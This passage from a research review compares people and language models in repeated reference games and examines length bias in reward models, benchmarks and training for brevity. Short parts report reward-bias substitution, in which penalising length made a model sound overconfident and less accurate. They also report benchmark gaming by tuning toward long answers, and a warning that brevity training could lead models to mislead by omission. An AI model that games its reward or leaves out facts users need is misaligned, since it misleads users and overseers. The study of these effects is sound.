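Jones and colleagues also measured how much wording a pair kept from one block to the next. For two descriptions of the same figure, the score is the number of different words they share divided by the number of different words across both. Model pairs scored about twice as high as pairs of people by the last block, but this measure penalises shortening. A director who cuts "a person ice skating with two arms" to "person ice skating" adds no new words but scores only 3/7, or 0.43. In a mixed pair, if GPT-5 uses 50 different words for a figure and the person then uses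 ten, the score is at most 0.2. The low overlap in mixed pairs, which rose only from about 0.23 to 0.3, is therefore partly due to the difference in length between the descriptions.

Directors generally repeated more of a description that had worked than of one that had failed. People did this with either kind of partner, and GPT-5 did it with another copy of itself. When GPT-5 directed a person, Jones and colleagues found no reliable difference. This could explain some of the mixed pairs' trouble, because a matcher who has learned what a phrase means gains little if the director then drops it. But the partners took turns directing, so the earlier description was often the person's own. GPT-5 may have ignored whether a description had worked, or it may have been slow to adopt someone else's wording. The published examples include names that people proposed and the model did not use.

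### How pairs of models reached 99%

Jones and colleagues suggest that copies of GPT-5 succeed together because they share ways of interpreting the figures. If so, their advantage should have been greatest in the first block, when the partners had no shared history. But the model pairs began at 56%, about the same as the mixed pairs and far below people. They rose to 86% in the second block, after both partners had seen the right answer for every figure.

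By then the matcher may no longer have needed to interpret a figure the way the director did. If the figures keep their labels, a model can find the earlier description that shares the most words with the new one and choose the figure that was correct that time. This method works well with long descriptions that hardly change. A person can't recall 58 words about each of ten figures, so it would help a human matcher much less.

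Some models do seem to understand messages better when they have seen the earlier rounds of the same conversation. In *Context informs pragmatic interpretation in vision–language models*, Tan, Prystawski and colleagues (2025) gave four open models the messages from human games with twelve tangrams. Without any history, the models scored only slightly above the 8% expected from guessing. When they were also given the earlier rounds of the same game, with the correct answers, they reached about 80%. With a history from other groups' games, they reached only 30% to 50%, so general practice with the task was not enough to match that result.

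Tan and colleagues then left out the picture. Most of the models did worse, but Llama 3.2 did better in most conditions, which suggests that it relied mainly on the text. All four models are smaller than GPT-5, and no one has run the same check on Jones and colleagues' game. Hiding the figures from the matcher after the first block would show how much of the 99% depends on seeing them.

### Telling a model to write like a person

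Hua and Artzi tried several prompts for shorter messages in 2024, in a game with four photographs that each came up six times. When the prompt gave only the rules of the game, messages from GPT-4, Gemini and Claude got longer. An instruction based on Grice's Maxim of Quantity shortened Claude's messages and, to a lesser extent, GPT-4's. A direct instruction to make messages shorter every time shortened them for all three models, but the models kept introducing new words, so the listener had to interpret a new phrase each time. Length and wording both followed the human pattern only when the prompt also told the models to reuse words from their earlier messages.

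The listener in those tests was GPT-4. Jones and colleagues' second experiment tested how well such messages work with people. They used a new prompt to ask GPT-5 for analogies and for very short descriptions that became even shorter over the game. They adjusted the prompt in games between copies of the model until the descriptions resembled human ones. In their example, the model first calls a figure a "leaping dancer" and lists its triangles and limbs, but by the fifth block it gives only the two-word name.

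In the experiment, 39 people played with GPT-5 under the original prompt, 39 played with it under the new prompt, and 64 played with each other.

| | New prompt compared with the original | New prompt compared with two people |
|---|---|---|
| Length | shorter | no reliable difference |
| Accuracy | higher (p = 0.04) | lower (p < 0.001) |
| Word overlap | no reliable difference | lower (p = 0.004) |
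| People who thought their partner was human | 59%, up from 12% | 59%, against 84% |

The prompt changed the style about as intended. Just over half of the descriptions in these games were analogies, and 12% were geometric. GPT-5 also repeated more of a description after a success. People could no longer reliably tell that it was a model, but they still understood it less well than they understood each other.

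Jones and colleagues conclude that insensitivity to length is not why mixed pairs fail. Their experiment shows that messages of human length aren't enough to produce human accuracy. But the prompt changed both the length and the kind of description, so the experiment doesn't show how much length matters. Analogies may have helped people while brevity hurt them, especially in the first block, when a matcher who was unsure had no way to ask. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to test one prompt for analogies of any length and another for short geometric descriptions.

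The best evidence that partners need similar ways of interpreting the figures comes from the games used to develop the prompt, where copies of GPT-5 wrote as briefly as people and still reached very high accuracy and overlap. A few words from GPT-5 were evidently enough for another GPT-5 but often too few for a person. However, these games were not part of the registered plan, and Jones and colleagues had tuned the prompt on them without human players. The prompt may simply have suited copies of the model better.

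### What else could explain the remaining gap

The new prompt mainly changed how GPT-5 wrote, but GPT-5 was the director in only half of the rounds. In the other half it had to interpret a person's description, and a better writing style does little to help with that. Tan and colleagues found that their models trailed people most on messages with words for body parts, such as "leg" and "arm", and some words for direction, such as "behind". The gap was no wider than usual for messages with "triangle" and "square". People describe tangrams largely as bodies in poses, so a model with this weakness would miss much of what a human director writes. Jones and colleagues report accuracy for the pair as a whole, so their results don't show whether most errors came when the person or the model was directing.

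This also raises the question of whether models see the figures differently from people or just less well. *SceneGram* (Junker and Zarrieß, 2025) compared names for 37 tangrams from 110 people and four models from LLaVA, an older open family. Less than 30% of the models' names also appeared among the human names for the same item. This may overstate the difference, because each item had only ten human answers and people also disagree a great deal. Only 34% to 40% of the human names appeared in an earlier, larger collection of human descriptions, compared with 34% to 55% of the models' names.

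The models differed from people more clearly in how varied their answers were. The most common name for an item made up about a quarter of the human answers, but 79% of the answers from the largest model. Two answers from that model would both be the most common name at least 62% of the time (0.79 × 0.79), while two people would choose the same name at most about 28% of the time. The sampling settings exaggerated this difference somewhat, because they excluded the models' less likely answers.

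A shared favourite name is useful only if it distinguishes one figure from the rest. In Junker and Zarrieß's example, the largest model mostly called a shape a house where people saw a crab or a bowl. If GPT-5 has similar habits, two copies could agree that a figure looks like a standing person and still fail, because all ten figures do. That would fit the pairs' poor results in the first block. Vaduguru and colleagues had a related problem, because their model could not give different tangrams distinct descriptions until they tuned its vision component on descriptions written by people.

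Mixed pairs can also do worse than other pairs when the objects are visually unambiguous. In *Shaping Shared Languages* (Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and colleagues, 2025), partners used made-up words to communicate about objects that differed only in shape, colour and number. People saw pictures, while the model, Llama 3 70B, received the three properties as text. Partners alternated roles and chose among four objects. Human pairs improved from 52% to 80% over four rounds. Mixed pairs also improved, but reached only about 66%, below both the human pairs and the model pairs.

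Differences in how people and models see the objects can hardly explain that gap. But they did form words differently. Pairs of models often used one word for several objects and left the matcher to work out the meaning from the available choices, whereas people preferred a separate word for each object. There were only 15 pairs of each kind, and the task is far from ordinary language, but the result shows that a shared way of dividing up the objects may not be enough for people and models to understand each other.

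People may also try less hard with a machine. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration*, cite a 2016 study by Corti and Gillespie in which people were less likely to repair misunderstandings when they believed their partner was an AI. This is unlikely to explain most of the gap in the tangram game. People wrote longer messages to GPT-5 than to other people, which suggests they were still trying. Accuracy also stayed low under the new prompt, even though most players then believed GPT-5 was a person. Kouwenhoven and colleagues found no significant difference in success between people who believed their partner was human and people who did not.

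### Why model pairs improved here and declined with the baskets

Zeng and colleagues found that pairs of GPT-5.2 got steadily worse at matching baskets. Wang and colleagues report a third case, in which pairs of GPT-5 did well from the beginning.

| | Jones and colleagues | Zeng and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model and reasoning setting | GPT-5, low | GPT-5.2, none | GPT-5, high |
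| Objects | 10 tangram figures | 12 baskets, plus extras for the matcher | 20 coloured tangram pieces |
| Director's target | one marked figure | the next basket in a grid of 12 | one marked piece |
| Roles | swap every round | fixed | swap after a correct guess |
| Feedback | after each guess | after all 12 baskets | after each guess |
| Free conversation | no | yes | yes |
| Accuracy at first | 56% | 92% | 96% (first 20 rounds) |
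| Accuracy later | 99% | 77% | 95% (all rounds) |

Success also fell in Wang and colleagues' later rounds, but that was probably because a leaked tag ended each session. The other two studies do conflict, partly because their pairs started at different levels of accuracy. Pairs that start at 56% correct have much more room to improve with feedback than pairs that start at 92%.

How each task presents the target probably matters too. In the basket task, the director had to keep its place in a sequence of twelve, and some of the lost accuracy came from describing baskets in the wrong order. A director with one marked figure can't make that mistake. In the corrected follow-up to the basket study, accuracy stayed high even though the roles were still fixed and the partners could still talk freely, so neither condition makes a decline inevitable.

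Feedback after each guess may have helped Jones and colleagues' pairs by keeping an error from carrying over to the next object and by letting them link each description to the right figure before many others came up. The basket pairs got no feedback until they had placed all twelve objects.

Swapping roles might help because each partner then has to use the words it has just interpreted. *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* (Toquebiau, Botoko Ekila and colleagues, 2026) studies populations of small neural networks in which every network both speaks and listens, and listeners learn to imitate the speaker's choice of word. Toquebiau and colleagues argue that models in which agents can only speak or only listen leave out part of how shared words arise. But their networks change their internal settings after every exchange, whereas two copies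 of GPT-5 can learn only from the record of the game.

The number of objects is a less likely cause, since Wang and colleagues' pairs managed with twenty. Free conversation could help or hurt, because it lets partners clear up misunderstandings but also fills the record with confirmations that the model has to read through. Jones and colleagues' experiments also provide no evidence about over-confirmation, because the matchers could not write back.

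No study has isolated the effect of feedback, roles, the number of objects or the freedom to converse. Only the reasoning setting has been tested separately. In a few extra sessions run by Zeng and colleagues, accuracy held up better at the low setting, which Jones and colleagues had used. Games between models need no human participants, so researchers could repeat the basket task with one marked basket at a time, then with feedback after each placement, then with alternating roles, and see which change stops the decline in accuracy.

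## Whether charging for words in training makes models concise

If models write long descriptions because nothing penalizes them for extra words, training with a length penalty should make the descriptions shorter. Ordinary training has often rewarded extra words instead.

### How training came to reward length

After a language model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further on judgements of its answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a second model, the reward model, is trained to predict which one people will prefer. Developers then adjust the language model until its answers get high scores from the reward model. If longer answers get higher scores, the language model learns to write longer answers, even when the extra text isn't useful.

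In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues trained small Llama models on three collections of preferences: people's ratings of answers to general questions, upvotes on technical questions, and conversations with automatically generated preferences.

| | General questions | Technical questions | Conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer was preferred | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
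| Tokens per answer before this training | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Tokens per answer afterwards | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of the gain in reward not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Wins against the starting model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Wins after training on a reward for length only | 56% | 59% | 64% |

Other language models judged the wins in the last two rows. For the bottom row, the researchers dropped the reward model and rewarded answers only for coming close to a target length, which worked about as well. On the general questions, this model wrote 118 tokens per answer, about half as many as the one trained with the reward model, and won nearly as often. Most of the added length therefore gained very little, even though the judges may themselves favour long answers.

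The preference data favoured longer answers only slightly, but the reward models favoured them more strongly. They learned little from most pairs, and when they made a confident prediction, they mostly scored the longer answer higher, even when that was wrong. Subtracting a length penalty from the reward didn't fix this. Training then failed to raise the reward in two of the three settings. In the third, answers fell from 94 tokens to 72 but won only 44% of comparisons with the longer ones.

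Benchmarks had a similar bias toward longer answers. In AlpacaEval, a popular test of chatbots, a language model compares a chatbot's answers to 805 requests with those of a baseline model. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) reports that the baseline, a version of GPT-4, won 22.9% of comparisons against its own standard answers when told to be concise and 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible.

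To correct for this, they fitted a statistical model that predicts the judge's choice from the chatbot's identity, the difference in length and the difficulty of the request. They then used it to calculate what the judge would have chosen if both answers had been equally long. The range narrowed to 41.9–51.6%, and the ranking of chatbots matched people's votes more closely. Open models trained on human feedback fell furthest in the ranking, which suggests that some developers had tuned their models to exploit the benchmark's bias toward longer answers.

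### Length bias in 2026

More recent evidence is mixed. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), an analysis of human preference data, found that chosen answers were less than 2% longer than rejected ones (an average of 956 characters against 940). *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested whether language models acting as judges prefer a padded version of an answer to the original. On a scale where zero means no preference, three of the five judges favoured the padded version by 0.24 to 0.44, while Claude leaned slightly against it (−0.12).

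Some reward models are now biased against length. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) gave five reward models correct and incorrect solutions to school mathematics problems. The correct solutions were either about 171 words long or drawn out to about 477. An older model could not distinguish correct from incorrect solutions at normal length, but it scored the correct solution higher much more often when that solution was long. Several of the newest models more often scored a shorter, wrong solution higher when the correct one was long. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length, and apparently overcorrected.

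Chatbots still differ widely in how much they write beyond what a prompt needs. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (Borisov, Gröger and colleagues, 2026) tests them on 304 prompts for which a very short reply is enough. Some prompts, such as "42" or a row of dots, are too unclear to answer and need only a request for clarification. The rest need only a simple fact or a single line of code. The paper counts the characters in each reply beyond a minimal sufficient answer and takes the median for each kind of prompt. The table shows five of the 76 entries. Some models have two entries, one with reasoning and one without.

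| Excess characters | Average of the three | Unclear messages | Simple facts | One line of code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 23 | 18 | 36 | 14 |
| GPT-5.2 | 87 | 190 | 50 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 97 | 218 | 51 | 23 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 226 | 335 | 87 | 257 |
| GLM-4.5 | 1,427 | 1,200 | 986 | 2,096 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, was the least wordy model. Newer models tended to write a little more, but the correlation with release date was only 0.21 across 57 models, which could be due to chance.

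GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 ranked ninth and eleventh for brevity on the benchmark. But with Claude as director, they wrote more in the basket task than any other pair of models. Each benchmark prompt stands alone, so a model can do well without adjusting to a partner. A developer may therefore fix a model's general wordiness without fixing its failure to shorten its messages with a partner.

### Whether models shorten without special training

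Hua and Artzi were the first to test whether models that take images become briefer in a repeated reference game. They compared five models from 2023 and early 2024 with recordings of 54 games between people. None of the models became briefer on its own. The two open models, IDEFICS and LLaVA, mostly repeated their first message.

The researchers then gave these two models each human transcript and an altered copy in which the director repeated the opening descriptions in every round. Both models assigned the repetitive copy a higher probability in all 54 cases. Their training had made repetition the more likely continuation, which added to the problem of having no reason to be brief.

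Only specific prompts helped the three stronger models, GPT-4, Gemini and Claude. Even the instruction based on the Maxim of Quantity had little effect until the researchers added a hint to consider how the amount of information needed might change over the game. Telling the models to write less each time left their wording unstable. In one human game, "dirty truck going towards the bridge" became "dirty truck" and stayed that way. GPT-4, told to write less, called the same photograph "bridge construction", then "overpass work" and finally "concrete mixer". Telling the models to reuse their earlier words fixed this, but Hua and Artzi consider it a poor solution because it specifies the desired behaviour for one particular game.

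The models did much better as matchers. When the photographs appeared only once, at the start, GPT-4 and Claude eventually identified every target from the short names that people had developed with each other. Their accuracy fell to about chance when the researchers swapped the pictures around in the last round, so they weren't relying only on the resemblance between new messages and old ones. These models could use a conversation's history to understand a short name long before anyone had got them to produce one unprompted.

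### Rewarding the shortest message that works

Vaduguru and colleagues used training instead of instructions. They started with Gemma 3, an open Google model with 12 billion parameters, in a version that Google had not yet tuned to follow instructions. One copy acted as director. Another copy, which they had trained to match captions to pictures, acted as matcher. The two played with four photographs, each of which became the target once in each of five rounds. For every target, the procedure had four steps:

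1. The director writes four different descriptions, based on the photographs and the game so far.
2. The matcher makes a separate guess from each description.
3. The shortest description that led to a correct guess wins. The researchers pair it with every description that was longer or led to a wrong guess.
4. One of the four descriptions, chosen at random, goes into the record of the game together with the matcher's guess, and play moves on to the next target.

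After 500 games, the researchers trained the director on these pairs by preference optimisation.

Suppose all four photographs show buses, and the target is a red one beside a church. In the first round, the director might produce these invented descriptions:

| Description | Words | Matcher's guess | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the bus" | 2 | wrong | loses, although it is the shortest |
| "red bus by the church" | 5 | right | wins |
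| "a bus on a busy city street with people waiting" | 10 | wrong | loses |
| "a red double-decker bus parked next to an old stone church" | 11 | right | loses, because a shorter one worked |

This target yields three training pairs, and "red bus by the church" is the preferred message in all three. By the fourth round, the record shows that the matcher has found the picture from those five words. If the director now tries "church bus", the matcher will probably understand, and the shorter message will then be preferred.

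No step in the training compares a message with those from earlier rounds or tells the director to become briefer over time. The training rewards the short message in the fourth round only because the matcher, which has the same record as the director, now shares enough common ground to understand it.

The researchers then tested the trained director with human matchers in 63 games with photographs and 60 with tangrams. The table shows how the results changed over a game.

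| | Photographs | Tangrams |
|---|---|---|
| Length of messages | −41% | −29% |
| Success | +16% | +27% |
| Time people took to respond | −52% | −35% |

People would have become faster with any director as they got to know the pictures. But in the last round, they also responded faster to this director than to the other versions of Gemma in the comparison. The clock started when the description appeared, so part of that advantage must come from shorter reading time. The faster responses alone therefore don't show that people found the short names easier to interpret.

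Two variants showed why the training must reward both success and brevity. When Vaduguru and colleagues trained the director to favor any correct description over any incorrect one, regardless of length, its messages grew 7% longer over the game. This director reused its earlier words, but by repeating whole messages. When they trained it to favor the shorter description whether or not it worked, the messages were brief, but GPT-5-mini, which stood in for a human matcher in this test, scored close to the 25% expected from guessing.

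The director trained for success alone was more accurate with people than the one trained for both success and brevity. People who played the game with photographs had no clear preference between the two directors.

The effect also varied with the model and its settings. Pixtral, another open model, shortened its messages by 13%, from about nine words to just under eight. With tangrams, every version of Gemma repeated the same description in each round if it always chose the most likely next word. Its descriptions got shorter only after the researchers made its word choices more random.

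### Learning from people who shorten

Hua and colleagues trained models on examples of people shortening their references, with no penalty for using more words. They extracted the examples from 2,000 television scripts, using software to identify the phrases in each script that referred to the same thing. In an episode of *Frasier*, for instance, the title character says he will be co-hosting "the Seattle Christmas parade" and later calls it "the parade".

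This gave the researchers two kinds of training pair. In about 11,000 pairs for later mentions, the model should prefer "the parade" to the full name. In about 10,000 pairs for first mentions, it should prefer the full name, because a listener who has not heard of the parade would not know which one the speaker meant. The researchers also taught the models to write a special token before anything already mentioned in the conversation, to mark that a shorter phrase might be enough.

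They trained Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, then tested them on the text-only game about everyday items, which was not part of the training. Each item came up six times, and GPT-4o-mini played the matcher.

| Characters per message | First round | Sixth round | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 after training | 42.1 | 31.0 | −26% |
| Llama 3.1 after training | 48.4 | 41.6 | −14% |

Before this training, neither model became more efficient over the game. Afterwards, both also kept their wording more stable, and their accuracy rose until it was close to that of the original models. Excluding directors who kept changing their wording, human directors' messages were down to 17.3 characters by the sixth round. Gemma's final messages were still about 1.8 times that length, and Llama's were 2.4 times.

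The training barely harmed the models' other abilities. On MixEval-Hard, a broad test scored out of 100, Gemma gained 0.2 points and Llama lost 0.8. For comparison, a version of the same Llama model that Nvidia had trained further for mathematics and reasoning lost 6.3.

The training also made Gemma more concise in a more practical task. Hua and colleagues took 481 points in help dialogues, on subjects such as social security and vehicle registration, where a human agent had shortened an earlier reference, and had each model write the reply instead. The trained Gemma referred to things more concisely than the original model in 121 cases and less concisely in 45, with most of the rest tied. It was about as concise as the human agents. GPT-4o judged only how concise the phrases were, so the test doesn't show whether a caller would have understood them.

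When the researchers left out the marker for repeated mentions, along with the first stage of training that introduced it, the models still improved on the help dialogues. But in the reference game, Gemma's messages became longer and its accuracy fell by up to 8%. Models trained only to imitate the scripts, without rejected alternatives, kept copying their first description.

### Ability or incentive

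With both training methods, messages became shorter while the matcher's success went up. This is strong evidence against the idea that the architecture prevents models from using common ground in this way, at least when there are only four objects and the model has a complete record of the game. It also fits the free-words explanation, under which penalizing words in training should make messages shorter over the rounds without making them fail.

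But training may have taught the director to judge how much it needed to say, as well as giving it a reason to say no more. The games that Vaduguru and colleagues used gave it 10,000 turns of practice, each with a signal about what a matcher could understand. The results therefore don't show that the models already had the ability to be concise and lacked only a reason to use it.

In one prompt, Hua and colleagues told models that every token had a cost and that they should use a shorter message if it was enough. On average, this barely shortened messages from the untrained models. Adding the hint about changing information needs shortened messages somewhat in Gemma, Llama and Claude, though their wording remained less stable than people's. Perhaps merely mentioning a cost in a prompt has little effect. But the hint added no further cost and only reminded the models that the history of the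 game matters, so part of their difficulty seems to have been working out from that history how much they needed to say.

Penalizing words isn't necessary either, since training on the television scripts worked without it. Hua and colleagues point out that their models only learned to match the pattern in the data. Together, the two studies suggest that ordinary training fails to teach a skill that models can learn from either a suitable reward or suitable examples.

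It is less certain how closely the learned skill resembles a conceptual pact. The special token marks what has come up before, not what this partner has understood. A director that shortened anything it had already mentioned could do well in either study. Researchers could test for this by replacing the matcher halfway through with one that had not seen the earlier rounds, as Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark did with people. A director that kept track of what its partner had understood would go back to fuller descriptions. Neither study tried this, and Hua and colleagues leave for future work the problem of making models more explicit again when a listener is confused.

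These games also differ greatly from the basket task. The models had at most 12 billion parameters, and their messages were short to begin with. GPT-5.2 described the baskets at much greater length, and nobody has reported using either method on a model of that kind. The matchers in the games could not reply, so the experiments provide no evidence on whether training can reduce needless confirmation.

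### What a short answer may leave out

Vaduguru and colleagues warn that a model trained to achieve its goal in few words could mislead people. It might persuade someone to buy a product by leaving out an important fact about it. In a reference game, a message that leaves out too much leads to a wrong choice, which counts as a failure in training. But a customer who buys the wrong product may not find out for months, and the mistake may never count against the model in training.

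Some evidence suggests that a length penalty can damage answers in other ways. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a three-billion-parameter Llama model using a reward model, and subtracted a fixed amount from the reward for every hundred tokens. The answers became shorter, but the model also expressed more confidence in them and got fewer open trivia questions right, although its score on a multiple-choice test did not change. The same training without the penalty did not change confidence or accuracy, so the penalty caused the harm.

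Lamparth and colleagues explain this as one bias replacing another. Once extra length no longer raises the model's score, training pushes the model towards other features that do, such as sounding certain. This explanation is plausible because Fein and colleagues tested five reward models, including Lamparth's, and all five tended to score a wrong answer higher when it expressed no doubt. Such substitutions are also easy to miss. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published attempts to correct biases of this kind and found that none reported enough evidence to show it had removed the bias instead of shifting it.

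Both this experiment and the reference games penalized extra words, but they measured success differently. A message in the games succeeded if the matcher picked the right picture, while an answer in this experiment succeeded if the reward model gave it a high score, which a confident wrong answer can also get. Training chatbots to be brief in ordinary conversation will require a better test of whether users got what they needed, such as whether they could finish the task without having to ask for something the answer had left out.

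## Whether extra words are a fault

The complaint that models describe too much rests on the second half of Grice's maxim of Quantity, which asks speakers not to give more information than the exchange requires. Grice was not sure that it belonged among his maxims. He suggested that a speaker who says too much may still be cooperating, and that the excess may be "merely a waste of time". He acknowledged a possible reply, that surplus information can confuse listeners by raising side issues and can mislead them, because they may assume the speaker had a particular reason for including it. He also thought the maxim of Relation, which asks for relevance, might already rule out the excess. He expected listeners to judge a long-winded speaker less harshly than one who said something he believed to be false.

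Extra words can waste a partner's time or mislead them, and these are different faults. A fourth full description of the picnic basket may only take the matcher a few more seconds to read, or it may lead the matcher to look for another basket.

### The cost of finding the shortest description

A programmer applying the maxim has to decide how strictly to take it. Dale and Reiter (1994) compared four interpretations in *Computational Interpretations of the Gricean Maxims in the Generation of Referring Expressions*. Their programs start with a list of each object's properties and choose a set that fits the target and nothing else in view.

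On the strictest reading, the program must find the shortest description that works. The obvious method is to try each property alone, then every pair, then every set of three, and so on. With ten properties to choose from, if the shortest description needs three, the program may have to check 175 descriptions. If it needs four out of 20, the program may have to check over 6,000, and if it needs five out of 50, over two million. The problem is NP-hard, which means that computer scientists know no method that stays fast in every case as the number of properties grows.

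A common shortcut is to pick whichever property rules out the most objects, then repeat. It is fast, but in one of Dale and Reiter's examples, with seven cups, it produces "the large red plastic cup" when "the large red cup" would be enough.

Dale and Reiter recommended a simpler procedure that does not aim for brevity at all:

1. Go through the properties in a fixed order, such as colour, type and size.
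2. Add a property if it rules out at least one object that is still possible.
3. Stop when only the target is left, and never go back to delete anything.

Suppose the objects are a white bird, a black cup and a white cup, and the bird is the target. "White" rules out the black cup and "bird" rules out the white one, so the result is "the white bird", although "the bird" would have been enough. In experiments with pictures like these, people generally say "the white bird" too. The psychologist Pechmann tracked speakers' eyes and found that they start talking before they have looked at everything. That is one likely reason for the extra word, since speakers would say "white" before noticing that the other objects are both cups.

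Dale and Reiter argued that a program doesn't need to find the shortest description if people manage without it. This is a good defence of a redundant word or two, but not of GPT-5.2's descriptions in the basket task, because their procedure adds a detail only when it rules something out. Once the lids had singled out the picnic basket, the procedure would stop before mentioning the lining. GPT-5.2 had some reason to add more, since it couldn't see the extra baskets in the matcher's pool. But the procedure accounts only for first mentions, because it keeps no record of the conversation and would give the same description of the same basket in every round.

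### How often people over-describe

*Do speakers and listeners observe the Gricean Maxim of Quantity?* (Engelhardt, Bailey and Ferreira, 2006) measured how often people add words they don't need. Ten students looked at pictures of, for example, an apple on a towel, a toy frog, an empty towel and an empty box. Each told a partner, who had the real objects, what to move where. When there were two apples, the students specified which one 98% of the time. When there was only one, "the apple" was enough, but in 30% of trials they still added something like "on the towel".

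The researchers then asked 22 other students to rate instructions from 1 to 5, and concluded that listeners do not consider over-descriptions any worse than concise ones. The ratings only modestly support that conclusion. In the first version of the test, "put the apple in the box" scored 4.91 and "put the apple on the towel in the box" scored 4.3, a reliable difference. Some of the other instructions in that version were flawed, so the researchers corrected them and ran the test again. The concise instructions scored 4.69 and 4.64, and the over-described ones 4.41 and 4.21. The concise instructions still scored higher, but the difference was not statistically significant.

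In a third experiment, students wearing an eye tracker followed the instructions with real objects. On hearing "put the apple on the towel in the box", they tended to glance at the empty towel, and they looked at the box about 300 milliseconds later than after the concise instruction. Almost all of them still put the apple in the right place. The delay was probably due more to this phrase than to redundancy in general, because "on the towel" can briefly sound like a destination, while "the red apple" cannot. Engelhardt and colleagues also cite a 1982 study by Deutsch and Pechmann, in which redundant colours and sizes seemed to help people find the object.

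In *Are speakers and listeners 'only moderately Gricean'?*, Davies and Katsos (2013) disputed the 2006 results. They found that speakers and listeners are sensitive to too much information as well as too little, and attributed the earlier finding to pragmatic factors. The original team replied in *Are listeners 'fully' Gricean?* that they had never meant to claim complete insensitivity. Both sides accept that people sometimes over-describe, but they differ on how much listeners mind. How often people over-describe also depends on the scene. Davies and Katsos (2010), summarising earlier experiments, noted that adults seldom do so when there are few objects and their features are easy to tell apart.

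All of this concerns one extra word or phrase in a single instruction, while GPT-5.2's descriptions averaged about 37 content words per basket in the fourth round. People's habit of adding a word or phrase shows that some redundancy is normal, but it is too small to show that this much is.

### How a redundant word raises the chance of success

In the model of Degen and colleagues, where words fit objects only imperfectly, the benefit of a redundant word depends on the other objects in view. A listener who hears the word u picks object o with probability

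P(o | u) = fit(u, o) ÷ (the sum of fit(u, x) over every object x in view)

If the speaker uses two words, their fits are multiplied together.

Suppose the target is a small blue basket, and the other four baskets are all big. The words score as they did for the pins: 0.8 or 0.2 for "small", and 0.99 or 0.01 for "blue". After "small", the listener finds the target with a probability of 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 4 × 0.2), or 0.50. "Blue" is redundant, since the target is the only small basket, but it can still help:

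| Colours of the four big baskets | Chance after "small" | Chance after "small blue" |
|---|---|---|
| four blue | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| three blue, one red | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| two blue, two red | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| one blue, three red | 0.50 | 0.80 |

These figures follow the formula as printed. In the last row, "blue" nearly rules out three baskets that "small" had not fully ruled out. In the first row, it rules out no baskets, so the speaker gains nothing by adding it.

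Degen and colleagues tested this with 58 pairs of people, who identified everyday objects for each other over text chat. Their displays included the four arrangements in the table. Speakers added redundant colours more often when more of the other objects differed in colour, and they added redundant sizes much less often. The model reproduced the proportions almost perfectly, though the researchers had fitted its five adjustable values to the same data.

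The best-fitting penalty for mentioning a colour or a size was close to zero for people as well, so they typed the extra adjective as if it took no effort. If models over-describe because words take them no effort, they differ from people in the effort of producing a whole description rather than a single adjective.

Extra words can also make up for a noun that fits poorly. People almost never call an ordinary banana "the yellow banana" when there is only one, but they almost always call a blue one "the blue banana", because "banana" alone describes a blue object poorly. Similarly, any short phrase for a basket without an agreed name fits loosely at first, and more detail compensates.

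Degen and colleagues did not model repeated references, but their formula extends to them easily. Suppose, using invented scores, that in the first round "the picnic one" scores 0.6 for fit with the target and 0.2 with each of three similar baskets. The matcher then has a 50% chance of finding the target. Adding "with two lids", which scores 0.9 for the target and 0.1 for each of the others, raises the chance to 90%. After three successes, "the picnic one" might score 0.98 for the target and 0.01 for each of the others. The name alone then gives the matcher a 97% chance, and mentioning the lids adds less than three percentage points. The pattern doesn't depend on the exact scores. A detail helps most when the phrase it supports is least certain, and a successful round makes the phrase more certain.

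### The people who kept changing their descriptions

How much models differ from people also depends on which people the researchers count. For their text-only game, Hua and colleagues recruited 200 human directors, who played with GPT-4o as the matcher without knowing it was a model. The directors earned a small bonus for each correct guess, and the instructions did not mention efficiency. The researchers removed 35.5% of the directors, about 71 people, from the human baseline.

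In the last three of the six rounds, when most directors had settled on a phrase, this group kept introducing different words for the same item. They also wrote more than the others and did worse, although both groups started out about equally accurate. Hua and colleagues concluded that these directors had probably misread the task and thought they had to change their description every time. The artificial matcher does not seem to have been the cause, because 30.6% of the games in a pilot study with human matchers fell into the same group.

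The researchers may well be right about the misreading, but they selected people by the behaviour they wanted to measure and did not filter the models this way. The human average for the last round therefore covers only people who settled on a phrase. That makes it a reasonable target for training but not a fair estimate of what people generally do. With everyone included, the human average would be longer and less stable, and the trained models would look closer to it. A difference would remain, because about two-thirds of the people developed stable, shorter wording without being told to, and none of the four untrained models did.

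The excluded group suggests another reason for the models' behaviour. If a third of people can take a repeated description task as a request for fresh descriptions, a model might too. Researchers could check by telling both people and models that they may reuse their earlier words. Hua and colleagues' more explicit prompts don't settle this, because they required reuse instead of just allowing it.

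### Length as a sign of uncertainty

People often become wordier when they are unsure, and older language models did something similar when answering questions. In *Verbosity ≠ Veracity*, Zhang, Das and Zhang (2024) called this verbosity compensation. They gave 14 models questions whose correct answers were at most three tokens long and told the models to answer as concisely as possible, with a single phrase if they could. They counted any answer longer than three tokens as verbose.

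Every model gave verbose answers on every set of questions. GPT-4 did so 50.4% of the time, and the averages ranged from 14% for the largest Llama 3 model to 74% for a small Mistral model. Some answers repeated the question, and others listed several possibilities. Asked what costumes some teenagers had to wear, one model replied "Pig, donkey, rabbit", when the answer was bunny costumes. Verbose answers were less accurate than concise ones, by about 28 percentage points on questions about research papers. They were also more uncertain on all five sets of questions. Zhang and colleagues measured uncertainty in open models by how low a probability the model assigned to its own words, and in closed models by how much repeated answers to the same question varied.

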